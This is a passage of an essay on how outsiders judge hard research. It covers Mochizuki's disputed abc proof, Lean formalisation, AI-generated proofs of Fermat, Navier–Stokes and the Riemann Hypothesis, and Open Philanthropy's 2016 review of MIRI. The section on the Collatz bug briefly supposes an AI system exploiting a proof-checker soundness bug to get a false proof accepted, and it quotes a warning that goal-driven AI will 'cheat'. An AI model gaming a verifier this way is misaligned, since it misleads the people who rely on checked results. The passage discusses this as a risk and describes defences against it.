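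Newer evidence on journals is mixed. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) links novelty to longer handling times, using about 700,000 publications. Editors may resist new ideas, or reviewers may need longer to check them. In the same year, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues reported that 49 journals, including *Cell*, accepted the more novel manuscripts at higher rates. They too measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the references. Their result is good evidence that editors aren't generally prejudiced against novelty, though scientists may send their strangest work to less selective journals or never write it up. Grant panels, unlike editors, judge work before it is done, so the result also doesn't contradict the finding that the NIH renews risky grants less often.

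### The missing denominator

People often cite Karikó's story as a reason to fund more neglected research, but the strength of that reason depends on how many equally neglected projects came to nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that supporting one such project properly costs $2 million and a success like hers is worth $100 billion. Funding all of them then pays if more than one in 50,000 succeeds. Funders have made a big mistake if there are 10,000 neglected projects for every Karikó, but they have been right to say no if there are a million.

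The studies of sleeping beauties come closest to providing this number, and they suggest that neglect alone is a very poor sign of hidden merit. A physics paper that has gone uncited for five years is about 19,000 times more likely to stay obscure than to wake in the sense used in *Dormitory*. But these studies count papers, and the projects that matter most here may never have produced any. Funders normally keep rejected proposals confidential, and a scientist who gives up after the fifth rejection and goes to work for a drug company is unlikely to publish an account of the abandoned project.

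Even a full archive of rejected proposals would not show which ideas were wrong and which failed because nobody paid for the next experiment. Karikó's project nearly ended for lack of funding, and if she had left research in 1995, her proposals would now look like any others that reviewers had sensibly turned down. Funding rejected proposals by lottery could show what that funding adds, but at a success rate of one in 50,000, a few dozen grants would almost certainly not include a success like hers.

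## Mochizuki's proof and machine-checked mathematics

By the time Karikó won her Nobel Prize, hardly anyone in her field doubted her result. Mathematicians have argued since 2012 about whether Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University proved the abc conjecture, and few can follow his papers well enough to judge. In November 2026 they faced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that computers had confirmed but no person fully understood.

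### The abc conjecture

Suppose two positive whole numbers *a* and *b* share no prime factor, and their sum is *c*. The product of all the primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, with each prime used only once, is called the radical. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so the radical is 330, far larger than *c*. For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so the radical is 6, which is smaller than *c*.

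The last column below gives the power to which one must raise the radical to get *c*.

| Sum | Radical | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 11 = 15 | 330 | 0.47 |
| 5 + 27 = 32 | 30 | 1.02 |
| 1 + 8 = 9 | 6 | 1.23 |
| 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343 | 15,042 | 1.63 |

In the last sum, 6,436,341 is 3¹⁰ × 109 and 6,436,343 is 23⁵. Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed the conjecture in 1985. It states that for any threshold above 1, however close to 1, only finitely many sums have a power above the threshold.

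A proof of the abc conjecture would have large consequences for number theory. For example, the conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem for all large enough exponents. Suppose that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ for some positive whole numbers without a common factor, which Fermat's theorem rules out when *n* is greater than 2. The radical of this sum is at most *xyz*, which is less than *z*³, so the sum's power is more than *n*/3. For *n* = 6 that is more than 2, and nobody had found a power above 1.63 when Mochizuki announced his proof.

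### Mochizuki's strategy

In August 2012 Mochizuki posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, on his website. His proof relied on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed largely alone and with its own vocabulary. He had done major work in the 1990s in anabelian geometry, which tries to recover a geometric object from a group of symmetries, so specialists took him seriously. Many of them met at a workshop in Oxford in 2015 to study the theory. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist at the University of California, San Diego, recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that the workshop was enlightening but led to no breakthrough.

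*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) illustrates the proof's strategy with ordinary powers. Squaring preserves multiplication, since 2² × 3² and (2 × 3)² are both 36, but not addition, since 2² + 3² is 13 and (2 + 3)² is 25. Mochizuki joins two copies of a number system by a similar operation, so they share their multiplication but not their addition. He then tries to reconstruct part of the addition in both copies from what they share, allowing a small error.

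This is supposed to limit the size of *c*. Each sum has a "height" *h*, which grows with *c*, and the operation multiplies *h* by a number *N*. If Mochizuki can show that the multiplied height still equals the original to within an error *E*, then *N* × *h* is at most *h* + *E*, so *h* is at most *E* / (*N* − 1). For example, if *N* = 10 and *E* = 18, *h* cannot exceed 2. Because *E* depends on the primes that divide *a*, *b* and *c*, limiting *h* limits *c* in the way the conjecture requires.

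### Scholze and Stix object

The German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki. In a manuscript called *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they located the problem in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, the step that produces the inequality. Each copy of the number system measures height on its own scale. Scholze and Stix argued that converting both scales consistently to a single one brings back the factor *N*, and the inequality then no longer limits anything. (A metre is 100 centimetres, but it does not follow that 1 equals 100.) They thought no small change could fix the argument.

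Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified his theory into a different one. He argued that the two copies need separate labels and that Scholze and Stix created the contradiction by merging them. James Douglas Boyd interviewed Mochizuki at length but came to share their objection. In a comment on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), a blog post by the Columbia University mathematician Woit, Boyd compares the labels to running the two halves of a faulty calculation on separate computers so that no error message appears. Another commenter quotes Scholze's verdict from 2020: "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work."

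Kedlaya disagrees with that verdict. After further meetings with experts, he concluded that the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication, but he still regards the status of IUT as unresolved.

The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal run by Mochizuki's own institute, and he was its chief editor. He took no part in the decision to publish them, and editors often publish in their own journals. But outsiders trust peer review because referees have no reason to please the author, and here his colleagues were in charge of choosing the referees. Scholze reviewed the published version for a mathematical database and said that it contained no proof of the conjecture.

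In a "final report" in May 2025, Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona claimed that Mochizuki's proof has a gap, that Scholze and Stix's objections are false, and that his own work completes the proof. Woit reports that Mochizuki and Scholze both reject this, and that every expert he asked was pessimistic about it. Woit hopes that Joshi will submit the proof to a reputable journal and that referees will either find the flaw or vouch for the proof.

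### Judging a proof without following it

Most number theorists did not have the months needed to study IUT and were not very confident that they would understand it afterwards, so they relied on proxies to judge it, as a funder would.

Mochizuki's reputation led mathematicians to consider his papers more seriously than they would have considered a stranger's. It helped less after Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, publicly disputed the proof, because there were then respected mathematicians on both sides.

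Mathematicians also watched how Mochizuki dealt with questions. He answered visitors and wrote long commentaries, but he declined invitations to lecture abroad and told critics that they had not studied the theory properly. A mathematician who comments on Woit's post as "DL" has pointed out eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over a decade. Typically the authors resisted for a couple of days, spent a couple of months trying to repair the error, and then withdrew the claim. That is one person's experience, and an author whose proof is correct would also refuse to withdraw it, but such an author can usually persuade at least a few critics.

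Mochizuki describes a vicious cycle in which people will not study his papers until they are confident that the theory is correct, and cannot become confident until they have studied the papers. Arrow's buyer of information had much the same problem, because he could not judge what the information was worth until he had it.

The most informative proxy was probably whether other people could use the methods. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and within a few years other number theorists had extended his techniques to prove further results. Work on IUT has stayed mostly within a small group around Kyoto. Treating the abc conjecture as unproved was therefore reasonable, and still is. Boyd thinks that geometers who don't care about the conjecture may still find uses for some of the techniques in the papers.

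### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant such as Lean could in principle remove the need for these proxies. Leonardo de Moura began writing Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software had no bugs. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks every step against fixed logical rules.

In Lean, "*n* is odd" might mean that there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies *k* = 1, and the kernel confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. De Moura's slides for a talk, *Lean*, show that the kernel rejects the proof if one supplies *k* = 2 instead, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. To prove that the square of any odd number is odd, one supplies the formula 2*k*² + 2*k*, since (2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. Checking the formula does not require discovering it or understanding its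 purpose. Long proofs consist of many such steps, and authors can start from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have already formalised.

Referees cannot always be certain that a proof is correct, which is one reason to check proofs by computer. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts how a panel of twelve spent four years on a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres and ended up "99% sure" that it was correct. Its main author, Thomas Hales, then led a project to check it by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. In December 2020, Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem that he thought might be his most important, writing, "Better be sure it's correct" (Quanta Magazine, 2021). A team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz completed the check in July 2022.

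People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended. If somebody formalises the abc conjecture but forgets to require that *a* and *b* share no prime factor, the statement is false, because every sum 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ has a radical of 2. If somebody requires *a*, *b* and *c* all to be odd, the statement is trivially true, because two odd numbers add up to an even one and so no such sums exist. Lean would accept a valid proof of that second statement a few lines long, but the proof would establish nothing about the abc conjecture.

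### The Collatz bug

The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 a bug let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

Logicians call such a fault a soundness bug, and it can affect far more than one conjecture. If a kernel accepts a contradiction such as 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number equals 0, so any equation follows. De Moura published an account of a soundness bug in the kernel on 1 August. A human author is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but an AI system that makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted might. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in Live Science's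 *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it.

The usual remedy is to run the proof through several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. If each of three kernels had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults were unrelated, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a billion. The real chance is somewhat higher, because programmers who work from the same description of Lean's logic may make the same mistake.

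Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has promoted Lean for years, summarized these concerns as four questions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a 2026 post on his blog, Xena. Is the formal statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

### Formalising Mochizuki's theory

Two groups have tried to formalise IUT. ZEN University, an online university in Japan, announced the LANA project on 31 March 2026, after two and a half years of secret work. The project's five core members include Commelin, Topaz, Kedlaya and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki who explained the theory to the others.

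Topaz says in ZEN Mathematics Center's announcement that the team kept returning to one point it could not get past, although it could now describe that point precisely enough to formalise it. Hoshi identifies the point as the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, where Scholze and Stix had also objected. The team did not know whether the proof had a gap or its members had failed to understand it. This counts against the proof more than most earlier failures do, because these mathematicians wanted to understand it and had an insider teaching them for over a year. Kedlaya has even said that he will spend "social capital" on persuading his colleagues if the result is positive. ZEN University's *Project LANA* (2026) contains the interim report on IUT that the team had promised for July.

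Mochizuki's own group is formalising the theory separately. In his April report, he described five stages, beginning with the disputed step, and said the group was early in the first. The group had written "skeletal" code for the last part of that step but was not ready to release it. He considers the logic simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it without misinterpretation.

A skeleton can show that a conclusion follows from some assumptions, but critics will want to know whether the objects in Mochizuki's papers satisfy them. Only a complete proof of the abc conjecture, starting from Mathlib, would make the argument about labels irrelevant.

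Lean cannot settle the matter against Mochizuki. Timothy Chow, a mathematician commenting on Woit's post, points out that nobody can formally prove that a person who claims to have a proof is bluffing. If every attempt to formalise IUT fails, Mochizuki can still say that the people involved were not good enough. Only a disproof of the conjecture would refute him, and Chow doubts that anyone believes one exists.

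### Fermat, fluids and 722 manuscripts

AI systems began to produce formal proofs far longer than any person could read. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof had 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to a technical report from Anthropic, people occasionally offered encouragement or commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Buzzard confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

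Number theorists already believed the theorem, so the main news was about what AI could do. Buzzard had funding for a five-year project to formalise it himself. According to de Moura in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Buzzard had laughed in April when somebody asked whether AI would help. His project still had a purpose after Claude's work, because he had also promised a document to help people understand the proof.

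OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, also from September, was new. These equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by speeding up without limit in finite time. Scientific American reported OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had proved a smooth flow can break down. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* puts the effort at about 10,000 AI agents working at once for some 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalise and check the result.

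Superinteressante describes the proof as logically flawless but says that mathematicians disagree about whether it answers the original question. The official problem leaves room for this disagreement. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven problems, will accept a proof of any one of four statements. In two of them, smooth flows last forever when no outside force acts. In the other two, some flow breaks down, and the solver may choose a smooth outside force. A proof that relied on a specially designed force could therefore satisfy the rules without showing that a flow ever breaks down when no outside force acts. A proof assistant's kernel cannot determine whether such a proof answers the question people wanted answered.

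Credit was also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using. OpenAI denied this. Computational Complexity (2026) traces the pair's approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. These results do little for an engineer who needs to predict a flow. *Navier-Stokes in the news* notes that people have solved the equations numerically for decades and that the theoretical properties at issue matter little in practice.

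In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Buzzard reports that about 45% of them came with some Lean code, and that OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the others because of a sign error. Those three are fewer than one in a hundred of the papers without code, but the share with errors could be higher, since nobody had checked them all. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically asked his four questions even about the papers with code.

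The first question is especially hard in physics. OpenAI also has a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a precise sense. Five senior scientists, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), describe in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* how they are checking that the proof's definitions match the standard ones. On 3 November they were still checking and hoped to finish soon.

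### The Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on the same day as the new Navier–Stokes result. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For large enough *s*, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

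The positions of these zeros control how regularly the primes occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula based on Carl Friedrich Gauss's work predicts about 78,627, an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million is at most about 550, and the limit for larger numbers grows only slightly faster than their square roots.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Volunteers checked the code within a day, and on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The communities also answered Buzzard's questions.

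| Question | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Mathlib already contained it, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and produced the same exported file |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's version |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof |

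The first answer is unusually strong because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis well over a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. On the fourth question, two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of further tests on all 175,187 files. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some extra checks were still running on 22 November and that the finished ones had found no errors.

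Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's tests cover this version too, but broader versions remain open.

Official recognition will take longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and had not decided whether Alpöge would get the money.

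The author's credibility mattered much less here than in the abc dispute. Alpöge works for the company whose product he used, and he announced the proof in the week of its initial public offering. He said that the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true figure as 60,000. Someone who behaved like this with a conventional proof might have struggled to find a referee, but even a stranger who knew no number theory could download the code for this one and run a checker.

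### What a correct proof can lack

According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" that the problem was solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Tao said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and he compared the work to strip-mining.

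William Thurston, another Fields medallist, had explained this kind of dissatisfaction in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought that people disliked the proof mostly because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, not because they doubted the proof. He measured mathematicians' success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

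Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistakes. As a young man he proved one important theorem after another about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but explained them too briefly for others to absorb. Within a few years most people had left the subject because they expected him to solve its remaining problems. He took more care later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces, and that field grew.

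De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and learn from. By that definition nobody has yet proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Their definition describes what mathematicians hope to get from a proof, but it makes it hard to say what changed on 20 November, and something did change. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true" or rely on a generalised version. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that, if the generalised hypothesis holds, a computer can determine whether a number is prime with a limited number of simple tests. Eric Bach later lowered the limit to about 106,000 tests for a 100-digit number. Such results no longer need their "if", even though nobody understands the proof that removed it. (The practical benefit is tiny in this case, because programmers already use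 random tests that almost never fail.)

Mathematicians had assumed the Riemann Hypothesis was true, so they hoped for new ideas more than for the answer. Tao said in March 2026 that people value such problems because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may well contain one. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of its methods, and *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team had cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. A few specialists could read that much in a year or two. If they find no idea they can use elsewhere, the Riemann Hypothesis will have been a poorer guide to important mathematics than almost everyone believed. The work of AI systems that do safety research would be harder to judge,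 since most of their conclusions could not go through a proof assistant at all.

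## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research

A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem is correct, but a funder of AI safety research also needs to know whether the theorem will help anyone build safer AI. In 2016 the American funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) tried to judge this for research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Open Philanthropy admitted it was not confident that it fully understood the research, and it published an unusually frank account of how it reached a decision anyway.

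### What MIRI was working on

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the danger that machines more intelligent than people might pursue unintended goals. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Its main programme was agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should work. MIRI's researchers thought that without such a theory, designers of a very capable system would make mistakes they could not foresee or repair.

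One problem MIRI worked on was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. For example, nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so a sensible gambler would put the chance that it is 7 at about one in ten. But under ordinary probability theory the chance must be either 1 or 0, because the digits of π follow from its definition. The theory assumes an ideal reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and no real computer has time to work them all out.

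MIRI wanted rules for guessing well in the meantime. The guesses should be logically consistent, so the chances of the ten possible digits should add up to 1 before anyone has calculated the digit. They should also reflect experience, so a reasoner that has seen each digit turn up about a tenth of the time should expect the same of later digits. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explains in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI had found a simple method for each aim but that the two methods did not fit together.

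In 2016 a team led by Scott Garrabrant found a method that achieved both aims, which they called logical induction. It works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. Suppose that, before each new digit of π is calculated, the market sells shares in "this digit is 7" for 2 cents each. A trader who buys them all will collect an average of 10 cents a share, and the profits will grow without limit. Garrabrant's method sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. The team meant the method as an account of what good reasoning is, and it is far too slow for practical use.

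The connection to safety is indirect. Soares did not expect advanced AI systems to work by proving theorems. He used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying a reasoner with limited time, and he doubted that anyone could make a system's reasoning reliable without understanding the principles behind that reasoning.

### Five results and twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent three finished papers, a draft, and logical induction, which its researchers had not yet written up. Four of the five concerned uncertainty about mathematics. The fifth was a proof assistant that could reason about proofs in a copy of its own logic. MIRI's motivating example was a program that must check a new version of itself before installing it.

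Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors reviewed each of the four written works. The advisors were Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all young researchers in machine learning or theoretical computer science. Open Philanthropy also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It asked the external reviewers how new, difficult and significant the results were, and left the advisors to judge whether the results would reduce the risks from AI. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research might matter, and talked many times with MIRI's staff. Finally, Dewey, two colleagues and the advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

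Lighthill spent about three times as long as Dewey, but he worked alone and had to cover all of AI. Open Philanthropy's procedure was much closer than his to the mixed panel Weinberg had recommended.

The review still had two weaknesses, the first of which was the choice of results. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer researchers because it wanted to know what additional staff would produce and to avoid older work that Christiano might have contributed to. Soares thought that another paper, on how agents can reason about one another, had a better than 40% chance of impressing external reviewers, but it was not among the five. No external reviewer saw logical induction, which MIRI considered its best result, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

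The second weakness was the advisors' commitment to a competing research programme. As MIRI (2016) pointed out when it announced the grant, all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed research on the kind of machine-learning systems that laboratories were already building. Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund such work. The advisors may have chosen that approach because it was better, but they were hardly neutral about MIRI's.

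### What the reviewers thought

The three finished papers got very different receptions in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The external reviewer of the proof-assistant paper called its results "an important milestone" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the advisors also thought it was MIRI's most impressive work, but doubted that it would ever matter, because future AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs.

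Reviewers were harder on the two papers about mathematical uncertainty. One complained that the method in "Inductive Coherence" needs a doubly exponential number of steps. If it needs 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for its *n*th approximation, the fifth takes about 4 billion steps and the tenth takes more than 10³⁰⁰. The reviewer was assessing the method as a way to calculate probabilities. Soares defended it as a step towards a definition, replying that earlier ideal methods could not run on any computer, however much time it had, so "doubly exponential" here mainly meant "computable".

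In the third paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", an external reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem and suspected they could be fixed with considerable effort. MIRI posted clarifications. This reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write out a correct argument in another month or two. The other reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the results in "a day or two". Both thought the paper was not important, but their estimates of its difficulty differed by a factor of at least ten.

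Open Philanthropy summed up the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the proof-assistant paper and the draft, which divided its reviewers. The advisors thought the five results together were about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" over one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially better. They also largely doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They agreed most strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, produced AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years.

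The comparison with a student measures difficulty more than importance. Open Philanthropy had asked how long it would take somebody else to get the same results, a natural question for an outsider because months of work are easier to compare across fields than importance is. Some of MIRI's supporters objected that the hard part of starting a new subject is stating the problem, after which the first theorems may be easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and a senior researcher there, had gone further before the reviews began, telling Open Philanthropy that useful safety techniques would probably have simple cores that reviewers would think they could have invented themselves, and that MIRI was usually still confused when it produced a difficult proof.

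Yudkowsky may have been right, since many good ideas look obvious afterwards. But a funder who accepts his argument can no longer judge MIRI's research by the difficulty of its theorems. It must judge the importance of the ideas directly, which Open Philanthropy felt least able to do.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid anything

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It thought one could make a case for any annual sum from nothing to $1.5 million, and chose the amount that seemed to signal its attitude most accurately.

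A major reason Open Philanthropy funded MIRI at all was that it doubted its own verdict on the research. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Other funders were unlikely to support such unusual research, so Open Philanthropy's money would make a large difference if the critics were mistaken. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people, with more varied ideas, to work on the risks from AI.

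Other reasons for the grant had little to do with the five results. MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals since 2001, when very few others were, and the advisors agreed that it deserved some money in recognition. Some of its staff had recently started work on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought might turn out better. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia, and that its undiplomatic communication had put some AI researchers off the whole subject.

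Although the research had not impressed anyone very much, Open Philanthropy in effect made a small bet on a group with a good record of noticing problems early. This follows Arrow's advice to support a variety of approaches while the evidence is weak.

### MIRI's prediction and what a poor review proves

MIRI acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and found most of the criticisms reasonable, but it did not accept that they showed a lack of progress. Before Open Philanthropy sent out the papers, its officer Nick Beckstead had asked Soares to predict how external reviewers would react. Soares warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

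| Paper or draft | Chance of "good" | Chance of "meh" | Chance of "bad" | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof-assistant paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressed, and found gaps in the proofs |
| "Optimal Predictors" (the draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Divided |

Soares was generally right to be pessimistic, but too pessimistic about the proof-assistant paper. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

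Open Philanthropy recorded MIRI's prediction that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. MIRI thought this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a poor review is only weak evidence that it had made little progress.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a group has made real progress. Reviewers give poor reviews to 80% of groups that have made progress and 90% of groups that haven't. Out of 200 such groups, 100 have made progress and 80 of those get poor reviews, as do 90 of the other 100. So 80 of the 170 groups with poor reviews, or 47%, have made progress. A poor result from a careful review would therefore lower the funder's estimate by only three percentage points.

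Extra reviewers help if they make their mistakes independently. Eight independent poor reviews would lower the estimate to 28%. But if all eight reviewers were unimpressed for the same reason, such as not knowing why MIRI cared about the problem, the eighth review would add almost nothing to the first.

The funder does not have to accept MIRI's view of its reviewers. A group with no worthwhile results could also predict poor reviews and be right. If good reviewers recognise real progress half the time, a single poor review lowers the estimated probability that the progress is real from 50% to 36%. The conclusion depends on how well outsiders can recognise progress in agent foundations, and in 2016 nobody had a track record from which to estimate that.

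Beckstead had invited MIRI to suggest a better test, but Open Philanthropy concluded that there was no compelling alternative to what it was already doing, such as talking to MIRI at length. Soares thought that much of the disagreement came from mathematical intuitions about which problems were worth pursuing, and that these were very hard to convey. He hoped they would become easier to judge as MIRI solved problems or failed to. One critic found this explanation alarming and thought that if a sympathetic officer could not see the work's value after 100 hours, MIRI was starting to resemble a mystical tradition. Soares said that a summary Dewey wrote halfway through had revealed many misunderstandings between them, and that he should have checked for these much earlier.

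### Daniel Dewey's 10%

Dewey published his own assessment of agent foundations in July 2017. He estimated a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help researchers to build aligned AI if they had little other safety research to draw on. He halved this to 10% because he thought other approaches would probably be enough. He considered the most promising approach to be training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

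Dewey's main technical objection was that he knew of no one who had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. Such descriptions already existed, and he expected that if they were going to help with advanced systems, some would already have helped with simpler ones. This is a good objection because it does not depend on how impressive the mathematics looks.

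Dewey also gave weight to the fact that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. He considered a case in which a lack of advocates seemed to be a poor guide to quality. He was fairly sure that MIRI's research on decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices, was a significant advance in philosophy, and a few philosophers who had studied it closely agreed. Hardly any others had taken it up, which he blamed on MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing. Agent foundations might have been neglected for the same reasons, but Dewey knew of no comparable group of experts who had studied it closely and been convinced. His own advisors had studied it and were mostly sceptical.

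Soares answered with the example of the C programming language, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That small decision was still causing security flaws decades later. The example shows that early design choices can do lasting damage, but not that a general theory of computation would have warned the designers about this one.

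Dewey thought a 10% chance of significant help with such a serious problem was worth something and that few others would fund the work, so he did not conclude that Open Philanthropy should stop funding it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the approach was promising, and he was ambivalent about funding more of the work.

### One outstanding researcher

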